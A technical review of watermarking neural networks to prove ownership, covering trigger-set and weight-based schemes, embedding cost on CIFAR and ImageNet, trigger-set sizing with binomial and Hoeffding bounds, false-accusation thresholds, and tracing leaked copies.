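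Both comparisons used only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, Adi and colleagues embedded the watermark only from the start of training, and Lukas and colleagues only in finished models. Their networks and tests also differed, so the two studies don't show how much less durable an ImageNet model's watermark is when it is added after training. Still, the removal results of Lukas and colleagues may underestimate the durability of watermarks that a model learns from the start.

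An owner who hasn't yet trained the model therefore has good reason to include a simple trigger set from the start. Measured by image count, it adds less than 1% to training on ImageNet, and the CIFAR results suggest that the watermark will last at least as long as one added after training.

### Counted images and measured time

That 1% may be too low, because software can take longer than the number of images suggests. MPAI timed two of the older schemes on small CIFAR-10 networks. The weight-based watermark of Uchida and colleagues took an average of 500 batches to embed and increased training time by 16.67%. The trigger set of Adi and colleagues took 504 batches and increased training time by 62.69%, about 30 times the 2% estimated from the number of images.

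Part of the gap could come from a separate pass through the network for the triggers or from slow loading of the trigger images, but MPAI doesn't break the time down. The percentages are also ambiguous, because the main text gives them as increases in training time, while a summary table gives almost the same figures as increases in time per batch.

This ambiguity matters for a large dataset. If every batch in a 100-hour run took 62.69% longer, the trigger set would add about 63 hours. If only the first 504 batches took longer, it would add about as much time as 316 ordinary batches. That is less than one pass through CIFAR-10 at 100 images per batch, and about 0.2% of a 30-pass run on ImageNet at 256 images per batch.

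The weight-based watermark should add proportionally less to training as networks and images grow. Its penalty depends only on the key and the weights of one layer, so the owner computes it once per batch, regardless of batch size. With the 256 bits and 576 averaged weights that Uchida and colleagues used, this takes 147,456 multiplications, fewer than the number of colour values in one cropped ImageNet photograph. A 16.67% increase is probably due more to how quickly small networks process a batch than to the method.

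The third method that MPAI evaluated alters weights at secret positions and needs no training batches. The time to insert the mark depends on how many weights the method alters.

### Attaching a separate network

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Free Fine-tuning*, set out to watermark a model without retraining it, at a cost that does not depend on the model. They cite a report that OpenAI spent more than $12 million to train GPT-3. At that price, a watermark that doubled the training would cost another $12 million, and one that added 0.8% would cost about $96,000.

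Their solution is a small network, a ResNet-18, that does nothing but recognise triggers. The triggers are images placed on chosen backgrounds. The owner trains the small network on 5,000 ordinary images and 5,000 triggers, fewer than 1% as many images as ImageNet contains. It has one output for each of the labels that the owner assigns to triggers, and one more for ordinary images. The owner then joins the two networks by adding up their probabilities for each trigger label $l$:

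$y_l = y_l^{\text{target}} + \alpha \, y_l^{\text{small}}$

Here $y_l^{\text{target}}$ is the probability from the owner's model, $y_l^{\text{small}}$ is the probability from the small network, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to the small network. The sum leaves out the output that the small network reserves for ordinary images. For an ordinary image, the small network should put almost all its probability on that output, so the answer hardly changes. For a trigger, the small network adds nearly $\alpha$ to the owner's chosen label.

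No other label can have a probability above 1 in the owner's model, so an $\alpha$ of about 1 should be enough to determine the answer. This matches the test results on Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, where the watermark success rate was 17.3% with $\alpha$ at 0.5, 34.7% at 0.75 and 99.8% at 1.

Wang and colleagues attached the small network to six ready-made ImageNet models. With backgrounds picked from a collection to suit the subject, such as a city street behind a car, the average success rate was close to 100% and average accuracy went from 64.3% to 64.2%. Backgrounds made by an image generator would be harder for an outsider to collect and imitate, but with them the success rate was only 65.2% and accuracy fell to 58.1%.

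The approach also had a 100% success rate on four vision transformers of increasing size, and it changed their accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The owner can reuse the small network on another kind of task. Wang and colleagues attached it to a speaker-recognition model by converting the audio into an image-like format, and 92% of the triggers worked.

Marking ten models, five trained on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100, took less than 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) in total because the small network needed training only once. Training all ten further on a conventional trigger set took more than 50,000 seconds (about 14 hours).

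That comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Fourteen hours for ten models is more than 80 minutes per model, whereas Lukas and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to add a trigger set to a CIFAR-10 model on a single processor. The networks and stopping rules differed, so the times aren't strictly comparable. At 12 minutes each, ten models would take two hours, and the attached network would still be about seven times as fast, though it might save no time if there were only one model to mark.

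There are no timings for ImageNet. The number of photographs shouldn't matter, since the small network has its own training set, but the resolution does, because the small network must accept images of the same size as the owner's model. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image.

The method also moves some of the computation from training to use, because both networks have to process every query. A ResNet-18 adds little to a very large model, but one of the six ImageNet models was itself a ResNet-18, and there it doubles the computation. Wang and colleagues timed the embedding but not the queries. DAWN has a similar drawback, since it needs no embedding but adds computation to every answer. For an owner with many customers, this extra computation could exceed what a conventional watermark would have required.

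Wang and colleagues did not report tests on extracted models either. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the method needs little extra training to watermark large models than that it helps against someone determined to copy one.

### The cost of finding settings that work

These figures are for one successful embedding, but an owner may need several attempts, especially on a new dataset. Lukas and colleagues had to change most settings of the entangled watermark when they moved from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. The weight on the mixing term rose from at most 4 to 64, the trigger pattern grew from 3 by 3 pixels to 5 by 5, and trigger batches became rarer.

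Lukas and colleagues had more trouble with the scheme of Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, which hides bits in the positions of class centres. It worked on CIFAR-10 with one centre for each class, but training on ImageNet became unstable with more than one centre. Accuracy dropped and the watermark loss did not settle, even after an extensive search for better settings. They eventually put all 100 bits into a single centre and trained on two ordinary batches for every watermark batch.

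Adding the watermark later saves the most time in a search of this kind. Trying ten settings from scratch on ImageNet would take at least 1,000 hours, or 1,500 to 2,000 for the entangled watermark. Trying them on one finished model would take about 16 hours, even at the slowest scheme's pace. The owner could use the finished model to narrow down the settings and then train from scratch once, although the best settings may differ between the two methods.

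Small datasets give only limited help in finding good settings. Jia and colleagues found that good settings depended on the dataset. On Speech Commands, a dataset of spoken words, many combinations of settings produced almost no watermark. They left it to later research to work out how the right settings relate to a dataset's properties.

### The cost of checking a suspect

Checking a suspect model takes very little computation, and the amount does not grow with the dataset. Testing 100 triggers takes 100 queries whether the training set had 50,000 images or a million, and reading a watermark in the weights takes a single matrix multiplication.

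A watermark with a low success rate takes more queries to verify. Jia and colleagues calculated that 30 queries are enough for 95% confidence if the success rate is above 23%, but that the number rises exponentially as the success rate approaches that of an unmarked model. They assumed that an unmarked model would match triggers as often as random guessing. On that assumption, an owner whose model has a thousand classes may need fewer queries for the same success rate.

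Before the first query, the owner needs unmarked models to set a decision threshold, and training them takes the most time. Training the 20 that Lukas and colleagues used on ImageNet would have taken 2,000 hours, over a thousand times as long as their slowest watermark embedding. They avoided most of this training by downloading published models already trained on ImageNet.

An owner with private data usually can't do that, because nobody else has trained models on the same task. At the $0.43 per hour that Lukas and colleagues give for renting their processor, training 20 ImageNet models would cost $860, compared with about $0.70 for embedding the slowest watermark. The cost of the test is proportional to training time, so it would be $20 million for a model that cost $1 million to train.

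## How many triggers does a large dataset need?

Adi and colleagues used 100 triggers for both CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and ImageNet, which has 1.28 million. The entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues takes about one trigger for every two training images. The numbers differ so much partly because a trigger set has to meet two requirements. An unmarked model must be very unlikely to match it by chance, which depends mainly on the number of classes. The marked model must also be able to learn it and keep it, which depends on the network, the training and the kind of trigger.

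### Matches by chance

Suppose the owner draws each trigger's label at random from $K$ classes. An unmarked model then gives the chosen label to any one trigger with probability $1/K$ and some other label with probability $1 - 1/K$. The chance that it matches one particular group of $i$ triggers out of $n$ and misses all the rest is $(1/K)^i (1-1/K)^{n-i}$. There are $\binom{n}{i}$ such groups. Adding up the chances for $m$ matches and every higher number gives the probability of at least $m$ matches:

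$P(M \ge m) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^i \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{n-i}$

This formula depends strongly on the number of classes but not on the number of training images. When Adi and colleagues trained their marked ImageNet model further on CIFAR-10, it still matched 24 of its 100 triggers. The probability that an unmarked model would match at least 24 is about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ if the original task had ten classes, and about $7 \times 10^{-50}$ with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

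| Classes | Matches expected by chance in 100 triggers | Chance of 24 or more matches | Matches needed to bring the chance below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 28 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 5 |

A dataset with more classes can need fewer triggers. Suppose a damaged copy of the model still gives each trigger its chosen label with a probability of one quarter, and the owner wants a 96% chance of proving the claim with a false-positive rate of one in a million. The owner then needs about 260 triggers with ten classes but only 30 with 1,000.

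### A simpler bound

There is also a shorter formula for choosing $n$ in advance, known as Hoeffding's inequality. Write $p$ for $1/K$ and $r$ for the share of triggers matched, $m/n$, and assume that $r$ is larger than $p$. For any positive number $t$, the chance of at least $m$ matches is at most the average of $e^{t(M-m)}$, because this quantity is never negative and is at least 1 whenever $M \ge m$. Each trigger adds either 0 or 1 to $M$, with mean $p$. A standard lemma says that for such a variable $X$, the average of $e^{t(X-p)}$ is at most $e^{t^2/8}$. Multiplying over $n$ independent triggers gives

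$P(M \ge m) \le e^{-tn(r-p) + nt^2/8}$

The right-hand side is smallest when $t = 4(r-p)$, which leaves

$P(M \ge m) \le e^{-2n(r-1/K)^2}$

Kallas and Furon (2022), in *ROSE*, use this inequality to work out how many triggers an owner should submit. They express the strength of a claim in bits: a claim of $R$ bits has a chance probability of $2^{-R}$, so 20 bits is about one in a million. Setting the bound to $2^{-R}$ and solving for $n$ gives

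$n \ge \dfrac{R \ln 2}{2(r-1/K)^2}$

The bound is safe but loose, especially with many classes. For 24 matches out of 100, it gives 2% with ten classes and about 1 in 90,000 with 1,000 classes. The exact figure for 1,000 classes is $7 \times 10^{-50}$. An owner who relied on the bound for ImageNet would prepare many more triggers than necessary. A computer can evaluate the exact sum quickly, so the bound is mainly useful for seeing how $n$, $r$ and $K$ trade off.

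### How small the chance should be

Jia and colleagues gave a minimum of 30 queries for 95% confidence because their statistical test treats the success rate as normally distributed and is valid only with about that many queries or more. The exact formula has no such minimum. With 1,000 classes, one match in 50 triggers would reach 95% confidence if an unmarked model really matched at random.

That standard is too weak against someone who wants to claim another person's model. Kallas and Furon note that if a random key passes the test with probability $p$, a cheat needs to try only about $1/p$ keys to find one that passes. A cheat may also find a way to construct suitable inputs with less work. In their scheme, the owner computes all the labels from a cryptographic hash of the whole trigger set and a secret key. Changing any trigger changes every label, so the work needed to forge a set grows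 exponentially with the strength of the claim in bits.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Secure neural network watermarking protocol against forging attack*, also use a hash, but they make each trigger image from the one before it, so that the whole set forms a chain. They set a much stricter limit of $10^{-32}$ on the chance that a forged set passes. They also want the real owner to succeed at least 99% of the time, assuming that the model recognises each trigger with 99% probability. From these two conditions they calculated a set size and a threshold for each number of classes:

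- 2 classes: 135 triggers, of which the model must match 130
- 10 classes: 38 triggers, 36 matches
- 100 classes: 20 triggers, 18 matches

With 1,000 classes, the same conditions require 13 triggers and 12 matches. Even by this strict standard, the 100 triggers that Adi and colleagues used on ImageNet are more than enough for one claim, as long as the model still gives the assigned label for nearly all of them.

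### When the calculation fails

The binomial formula assumes that an unmarked model matches each trigger with probability $1/K$, and that one match doesn't make another more likely. If the owner draws the labels independently and at random, without looking at the suspect model, both assumptions hold whatever the model predicts. Even if a ten-class model called every abstract picture an "automobile", each random label would still have a one-in-ten chance of being "automobile".

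In the entangled watermark, the owner gives all the triggers the same target class instead of random labels. If an unmarked model mistakes one "3" with a white square for a "5", it may well make the same mistake on others, so 100 of these triggers are weaker evidence than 100 independent ones. Jia and colleagues often saw false-match rates well below $1/K$, but this depends on choosing a trigger pattern that does not make the input resemble the target class. For example, a horizontal line near the top of a "1" would make it look like a "7", so it would be a poor trigger for that class.

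In *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features*, Li, Maharana and Guo (2024) choose labels that are even less random. Their triggers are training images that are ambiguous to the model, such as a horse with the colouring of a dog, and they label each one with the model's second most likely class. On ImageNet, an extracted model matched 82 of 100 triggers. An unmarked model matching at random would have practically no chance of doing this, but the p-value they report from comparing the two models is only about $10^{-7}$. If the test used 100 answers from each model, the unmarked model must have matched roughly half the triggers. An owner who chooses labels this way has to measure the false-match rate on unmarked models instead of calculating it.

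### A list to memorise or a pattern to learn

A model trained on 100 unrelated pictures with random labels has to memorise each pair separately, because nothing it learns from one helps with the next. A longer list takes up more of the model's capacity, but there is no obvious reason for the list to grow with the dataset. Adi and colleagues used 100 triggers, equal to 0.2% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 0.008% of those in ImageNet, and their marked models learned every one on both datasets. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025), which compares many kinds of trigger, also uses a fixed set of 200 training images, and most of the schemes it covers preserve accuracy on the original task quite well.

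The entangled watermark is a pattern tied to a whole class, so the network needs many examples of it. A trigger set half the size of the dataset would contain about 25,000 triggers for CIFAR-10 and 640,000 for ImageNet. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, so if all the triggers came from one class, the owner would have to use each image nearly 500 times. Jia and colleagues suggest that future versions could mark several source classes and link them to several target classes, which would also provide more images.

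The owner doesn't need all these triggers to check a copy. The pattern should also work on images that the model has not seen, so an owner might train on 25,000 triggers and test with 100. The estimate of half the dataset may be too high for ImageNet, where Lukas and colleagues succeeded with a smaller share of trigger batches.

A trigger set can also grow with the copy's training data instead of the owner's. *DAWN* (2019) deliberately gives each client wrong answers to a fixed share of their queries, and these become the trigger set of any model the client trains on the answers. Someone who makes ten times as many queries therefore gets about ten times as many triggers. The copy needs enough parameters to memorise them, but the designers expect a copy with too few to be too inaccurate on the original task to be useful.

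### How often the model sees each trigger

A fixed set gets more practice on a larger dataset if the owner adds the same number of triggers to every batch. With $N$ training images, batches of $B$ images, $n$ triggers and $k$ triggers added to each batch, one pass through the data shows each trigger this many times:

$\dfrac{kN}{Bn}$

With the settings of Adi and colleagues, each trigger is shown 10 times per pass on CIFAR-10 and about 100 times on ImageNet. With the same two triggers per batch, training on ImageNet could use 1,000 different triggers, each shown about ten times per pass, without taking any longer.

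It's less clear that the model would remember 1,000 triggers as well as 100. With 100 triggers and two per batch, each trigger returns after 50 batches on either dataset. With 1,000, it would return after 500 batches, giving the model more time to forget it. Adi and colleagues kept the set at 100, so their results don't show how much this interval matters.

### Experiments that vary the size

Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with sets of up to 400 triggers that look like random noise. Neither the accuracy on ordinary images nor the watermark success rate fell as the set grew. If they kept to the two triggers per batch of their main experiment, each of the 400 triggers appeared only 2.5 times per pass, or 150 times over 60 passes, a quarter as often as in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Adi and colleagues. An 18-layer network can therefore hold at least four times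 as many triggers as Adi and colleagues gave it, and the experiment did not reach the limit.

Kallas and Furon tested sets of 40, 64 and 128 triggers, which were ordinary training images with random labels. On MNIST, the model recognised 33 of 40 triggers and 112 of 128. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell by 0.05 percentage points with 40 triggers and 0.24 with 128. On CIFAR-10, the largest loss was 0.66 points, with 64 triggers. The models never recognised every trigger, perhaps because each trigger replaced an ordinary image and so appeared only once per training pass.

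A larger trigger set can also make up for a weaker watermark. When Kallas and Furon heavily compressed the CIFAR-10 test images, 33 of 40 triggers matched (82.5%), compared with 74 of 128 (57.8%). The larger set was still much stronger evidence, because the chance of an unmarked model doing as well was about $2^{-131}$, compared with $2^{-86}$ for the smaller set. To reach their one-in-a-million standard, an owner needs a success rate of about 38% with 40 triggers and 25% with 128.

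Li, Maharana and Guo found a case where more triggers helped very little. They varied the set from 50 to 200 on CIFAR-10 and measured how many triggers an extracted model recognised. It recognised 75 out of 100, but only 88 out of 200. They attribute this to CIFAR-10 having few images with clear features of two classes. They choose triggers by ranking all the training images by how close the model comes to choosing the wrong class and taking the top ones. A larger set therefore has to include less ambiguous images, which are less likely to carry over to a copy.

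The larger set was weaker evidence by the binomial formula. With ten classes, the probability of getting 75 matches out of 100 by chance is about $2 \times 10^{-53}$, compared with about $2 \times 10^{-35}$ for 88 out of 200. The true probabilities must be higher because the labels are not random, but the comparison shows that adding triggers can weaken the evidence. An owner with this kind of watermark should use only the best triggers. A larger dataset might help because it contains more ambiguous images to choose from.

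None of these studies varied the number of triggers on ImageNet. Li, Maharana and Guo tested a vision transformer on ImageNet, but only with 100 triggers, the number Adi and colleagues used. In one set of experiments, Kallas and Furon took a network trained on ImageNet and then trained it to classify CIFAR-10, so both the triggers and the task had ten classes. The success rate before any damage was at least 90% for all three set sizes, and accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points. This suggests that a network trained on a large dataset can learn 128 triggers, but it does not show how many it could learn while still distinguishing 1,000 classes.

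### How much room a model has

*Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021) defines a model's watermark capacity as the largest number of separate keys that an owner can embed before performance drops by an amount the owner chooses. Each key is a complete watermark, so it may need many triggers. The capacity is hard to calculate from the network's design, so the owner has to estimate it by adding keys and measuring accuracy. Very deep networks should have a large capacity because embedding usually changes only a small part of their weights.

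Li and Wang (2022), in *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks*, turn this into an upper limit. A model that can hold $T$ triggers at an acceptable loss can hold at most $T/n$ keys of $n$ triggers each. The results of Zhu and colleagues allow a rough estimate for ResNet-18, whose 400 triggers would make 10 keys of 38 on CIFAR-10 or 20 keys of 20 on CIFAR-100. Each key needs fewer triggers when there are more classes, so if a network trained on ImageNet could also hold 400 triggers, they would make 30 keys of 13.

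The identity message may also be too long for one model to carry. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, propose transmitting such a message over several rounds of verification. They also argue that capacity estimates should account for someone else overwriting the watermark with a new one, since a model may hold more information than would survive this.

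### Triggers used up in disputes

An owner may need more than one key because each public proof uses up the triggers it reveals. Li and Wang designed a trigger set that the owner can reveal in stages. Each trigger comes from a short code, and a public rule turns the code into an image and a label. The owner uses a secret key to make the last two codes and then works backwards with a one-way function $g$:

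$u_i = g(u_{i+1}, u_{i+2})$

The owner reveals codes from the front of this sequence. Anyone can check that the revealed codes fit together, but nobody can work out the next one, because that would require running $g$ in reverse. In Li and Wang's scheme, each new proof starts one code further along. With $n$ codes and $w$ in each proof, they calculate that the owner can withstand eavesdropping at least $n - w$ times.

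Adding one new code per proof is enough if the eavesdropper only presents the revealed codes as their own, since the owner can always show one more. But if someone has trained the copy to stop responding to the revealed codes' triggers, all but one of the codes in the next proof would fail. The owner would then need $w$ new codes for each proof, so a set of $n$ would last for only about $n/w$ proofs. With 38 codes per proof, a set of 400 would cover 10 disputes instead of more than 360.

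Adi and colleagues sketched another solution, in which the owner proves that the model gives the committed labels without showing the triggers. The proof uses a zero-knowledge argument, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. But the triggers must have wrong labels, and only a person looking at the images can confirm that. The owner therefore prepares a larger set, four times the security parameter in their analysis, and opens a randomly chosen half at the start. If the labels in that half are wrong, most of those in the hidden half almost certainly are too. The owner can reuse the hidden half without limit, but Adi and colleagues left an efficient version for later work.

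### Marking many copies

A company that gives its model to many customers may want to know which customer leaked it. The simplest way is to put a different trigger set in each copy. Each copy still holds only one set, so no model has to learn extra triggers. Kallas and Furon suggest adding the triggers while adapting a pretrained network to its final task. They found that 30 or 50 passes through the data were enough, but the approach did not work for their shallower models. *DAWN* also gives every client a different set, because it takes the triggers from that client's own queries.

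If each of 1,000 customers has a separate set of 100 triggers, finding the source of a suspect model could take 100,000 queries. An unmarked model could also match any of the 1,000 sets by chance. To keep the overall chance of a false match below one in a million, the owner would have to raise the number of matches required from 28 to 33 with ten classes, or from 5 to 7 with 1,000 classes.

*Multi-bit, Black-box Watermarking of Deep Neural Networks in Embedded Applications* (Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens) avoids the extra queries by using the same 30 triggers for every customer. Its three-step scheme is designed for models that run on phones and other devices, where a company may send out a very large number of copies.

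1. The owner sorts the classes into two groups according to the model's average outputs for each class. One group stands for 0 and the other for 1. On CIFAR-10, the two groups turned out to be animals and vehicles.
2. To make a trigger, the owner blends a training image from each group and adjusts the result until the model gives high scores to one class from each group and low scores to the rest. The model is then undecided between 0 and 1.
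3. Each customer gets a different string of 30 bits. The owner trains that customer's copy a little further, until its answer to each trigger falls in the group for the right bit.

There are $2^{30}$ possible strings, or about a billion. To identify a copy, the owner sends it the 30 triggers and reads off the bits. Leroux and colleagues tested this on three datasets:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Time to mark one copy |
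|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 98.4% | 98.6% | 2 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | wide ResNet | 93.2% | 91.8% | 8 seconds |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 77.5% | 47 seconds |

Marking a copy is fast even on ImageNet, but a loss of 2 points is large for only 30 triggers. Leroux and colleagues always used 30, so it is unclear whether a smaller set would reduce the loss.

The scheme also gives up the advantage of having many classes. Because it sorts the 1,000 classes into two groups, an unmarked model should match each bit about half the time, just as it would with only two classes. The chance of it matching all 30 bits of a given string is about one in a billion. But further training on ImageNet changed up to 3 bits in the marked copies, so the owner has to accept strings with up to 3 wrong bits. An unrelated model has about a 4 in a million chance of matching at least 27 bits of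 a given customer's string. With 1,000 customers, the chance of a false match with any of them is about 0.4%, but with a million customers the owner should expect about four false matches for every unrelated model tested.

When Leroux and colleagues reset the last layer of the ImageNet copy before training it further, up to 10 of the 30 bits changed. An unmarked model matches 20 or more bits of a given string about one time in twenty, so a match of only 20 bits would be weak evidence even against a single customer. Leroux and colleagues suggest adding redundancy to the strings so the owner could correct some errors. That would require more triggers for the same number of customers, or leave fewer distinct strings with the same 30 triggers.

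## Will honest models be falsely accused?

Unless the trigger labels are random, an owner usually has to run the watermark test on unmarked models to find out how often it falsely flags them. Testing the marked model doesn't show this, because training can teach it almost any answer, including answers that unmarked models would give anyway.

*Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (Guo and Potkonjak, 2019) makes triggers by altering pixels in ordinary images, in a pattern that encodes the owner's identity. When the pixels were placed at random on MNIST digits, an unmarked network recognised as few as 83.3% of them. The pattern alone therefore caused up to one wrong answer in six, and some of these could match the owner's chosen labels. A search for positions that disturbed the unmarked network less raised its accuracy to 99.3%. A network can learn to respond to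 the pattern in either position, so the marked model's success rate would not have revealed the problem.

On CIFAR-10, better positions cut the rate of false matches by up to a factor of ten, to about 1%. The search for these positions used only one unmarked network, but the rate was also low on others, including five newly trained ones that averaged 1.15%. If a claim requires 15 matches out of 20, an owner who estimates the rate per trigger at half its true value will underestimate the risk of a false alarm by a factor of more than 25,000. This calculation assumes that one match doesn't make another more likely, which is doubtful when every trigger carries the same pattern.

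### Thresholds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Lukas and colleagues used the method described earlier to set thresholds at p = 0.05 for all eleven schemes in their comparison. They tested 100 random keys per scheme on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet.

| Watermark | Threshold on CIFAR-10 | Threshold on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract images with random labels | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Images from an unrelated dataset | 14.9% | 0.7% |
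| Images with a stamped pattern | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Images with added noise | 48.7% | 2.3% |
| DAWN (wrong answers to some queries) | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| DeepMarks (in the weights, scored by correlation) | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Uchida and colleagues (in the weights) | 58.0% | 58.2% |
| DeepSigns (in the activations) | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Entangled watermark | 5.2% | 16.4% |
| Frontier Stitching | 53.3% | 71.6% |
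| Blackmarks | 62.3% | 80.7% |

The first five thresholds fell sharply, mainly because more classes make chance matches rarer. For 100 random labels from $K$ classes, a normal curve puts the threshold at

$\theta = \dfrac{1}{K} + 1.645\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{100}\cdot\dfrac{1}{K}\left(1-\dfrac{1}{K}\right)}$

The first term is the average match rate, and the square root is its spread. The formula gives thresholds of 14.9% for ten classes and 0.62% for 1,000, very close to the measured 15.0% and 0.66% for the abstract images of Adi and colleagues. The threshold for the watermark of Uchida and colleagues hardly changed because each bit of that watermark has two possible values on any dataset. With $K = 2$, the formula gives 58.2%.

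The normal curve is a poor fit for ImageNet, though. With 100 triggers, a threshold of 0.66% is less than one match, so a single match is enough for a claim. If an unmarked model matches each trigger with a probability of one in 1,000, it will match at least one of them 9.5% of the time, almost twice the intended rate. Requiring two matches would lower the rate of false claims to about 0.5%.

Noise triggers had a high threshold on CIFAR-10. These triggers all carry the same label, and an unmarked model may well assign most noisy images to the same class, so it can match nearly all of the triggers or almost none. A fixed cut-off of 40%, such as the MPAI standard's, would be too low for this scheme even with ten classes.

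### Why some thresholds rise

In Frontier Stitching, the scheme of Le Merrer and colleagues, the triggers have their correct labels, so an unmarked model matches a trigger by classifying it correctly. Having more classes therefore gives the owner no protection against false matches. Half of the triggers never fooled the owner's model, and other good models will tend to classify them correctly too. The rest are adversarial examples, images altered so that a model misclassifies them. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, but when it doesn't, the unmarked model matches the trigger.

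The choice of unmarked models may have contributed to the rise. For ImageNet, Lukas and colleagues used published models with many different architectures, while the marked model was always a ResNet-50. If alterations made for a ResNet-50 fool other architectures less often, the unmarked models would match more triggers. They also point out that training a model to resist adversarial examples can raise its match rate, even if the developer has never seen the owner's model. An honest developer who does this to make a model more reliable would therefore make it look more like a copy.

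Blackmarks divides the classes into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1, and uses adversarial examples that move an image from one group to the other. Random outputs would match half the bits regardless of the number of classes, which would put the threshold at about 58%. The measured thresholds of 62.3% and 80.7% are higher, so the unmarked models' outputs were not random. Most likely, the models responded similarly to the altered images. Blackmarks includes a step to reduce this transfer between models, but it was evidently not enough on ImageNet.

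The entangled watermark does not use adversarial examples, so its rise must have another cause. For its source and target, Lukas and colleagues chose the two classes that were most similar according to the model. These were deer and frogs on CIFAR-10, but tiger sharks and hammerhead sharks on ImageNet. The trigger square covered about 0.9% of a CIFAR image and only 0.05% of an ImageNet one. An unmarked model therefore received an almost unaltered photograph of a tiger shark and may sometimes have classified it as a hammerhead. If this is the reason, a larger set of classes can make false matches more common, because it is more likely to contain two that are hard to tell apart.

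An owner can't reuse a threshold from one dataset on another. With abstract images, applying the CIFAR-10 threshold of 15% to ImageNet would be safe for honest models, but the owner would miss a copy that still matched ten triggers, even though ten chance matches are practically impossible with 1,000 classes. With Frontier Stitching, the CIFAR-10 threshold of 53.3% would be too low for ImageNet, because more than one honest model in twenty, and perhaps most, would exceed it. The correct threshold of 71.6% avoids this, but the owner would miss a copy that had lost 30% of its triggers.

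### How many honest models are enough?

Even a correct threshold is only as reliable as the sample behind it. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of all honest models would pass the watermark test. The chance that none of $n$ randomly chosen honest models passes is $(1-f)^n$. An owner who sees no false alarms can rule out any $f$ for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is

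$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

The table applies this to the training times of Lukas and colleagues.

| Honest models tested, with no false alarms | Highest false-alarm rate still possible (95% confidence) | Training time, CIFAR-10 | Training time, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 8 hours | 800 hours |
| 14 | 19% | 14 hours | 1,400 hours |
| 20 | 14% | 20 hours | 2,000 hours |
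| 30 | 9.5% | 30 hours | 3,000 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 300 hours | 30,000 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 hours | 300,000 hours |

Twenty models without a false alarm are thus compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%. To lower that limit to 1%, an owner needs about 300 models without a false alarm. On CIFAR-10, this takes 12.5 days on one processor and costs about $130 at the rental price used earlier. On ImageNet, it takes almost three and a half years and costs about $13,000.

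Lukas and colleagues tested 2,000 pairs of key and model on ImageNet, but with only 20 models. The small number of models hardly matters for random labels, because the randomness is in the key. For Frontier Stitching or Blackmarks, a false alarm depends on how the particular model responds to altered images. Researchers would need to test more models, not just more keys, to measure how much that response varies.

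Testing wrong keys can still expose a bad threshold. *LineageMark* (2026), which proposes a way to mark a model for each of several contributors, tested 200 invalid keys against a threshold of 75%. An earlier scheme, ELLMark, accepted 176 of them, while the new one accepted one. If the trials were independent, the new scheme's true false acceptance rate could still be a little over 2%. The test also covers only wrong keys, so it doesn't measure how often the right key would falsely match an unmarked model.

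### Recent measurements on larger collections

Researchers who study language models can download unmarked models instead of training them, but many still test only a few. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), which trains secret prompts and responses into a model, checked for false alarms on 14 public models. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) used 8 to 11 independent models for each protected model. This second method identifies a model by its existing behaviour and embeds nothing, but its false-alarm rate is estimated in the same way. With eight independent models, finding no false alarms would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 31%.

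Larger collections often consist of related models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses LeafBench, a benchmark of 149 language models that all descend from seven base models. Its many pairs of unrelated models therefore repeat the same few comparisons between families. *Stemma* (2026) reports how many true descendants its method finds when the threshold allows 1% false positives, citing the serious legal and reputational consequences a false claim can have. This figure is more useful than an average over all thresholds, but a benchmark with 14 source models gives only a rough estimate of where the 1% threshold lies.

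Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) sampled the most unmarked models, 1,000, to test *RandMark*, a watermark for general-purpose image models such as CLIP and DINOv2. They calculated that the chance of a false detection was at most one in 10,000. Counting false alarms could not establish a figure that low, since even none in 1,000 models would allow a rate of 0.3%. Their figure also relies on estimates of how often the bits of each trigger match by chance, which they multiplied as if the triggers were independent. Their unmarked models included fine-tuned, compressed and distilled versions of an unmarked copy of the owner's model. These are valuable test cases, but 1,000 variants of a few models are weaker evidence about a model with a different origin than 1,000 separately trained models would be.

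### Testing many suspects

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, testing 1,000 honest models leads to about 50 false accusations. If those models were on a public website alongside ten real copies, and the test caught every copy, the owner would accuse about 60 developers, and five in six of them would be innocent.

To keep the chance of even one false accusation below 5%, the owner needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 20,000 for each test. Confirming that rate by counting false alarms would take roughly 60,000 unmarked models, or six million hours of training on ImageNet. If the triggers have random labels, the owner can calculate the rate instead. For a set of 100 triggers, this stricter rate raises the required number of matches from 16 to 24 with ten classes, and from two to four with 1,000. Random labels are therefore much better suited to searching a large collection than triggers whose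 false-match rate the owner can only measure.

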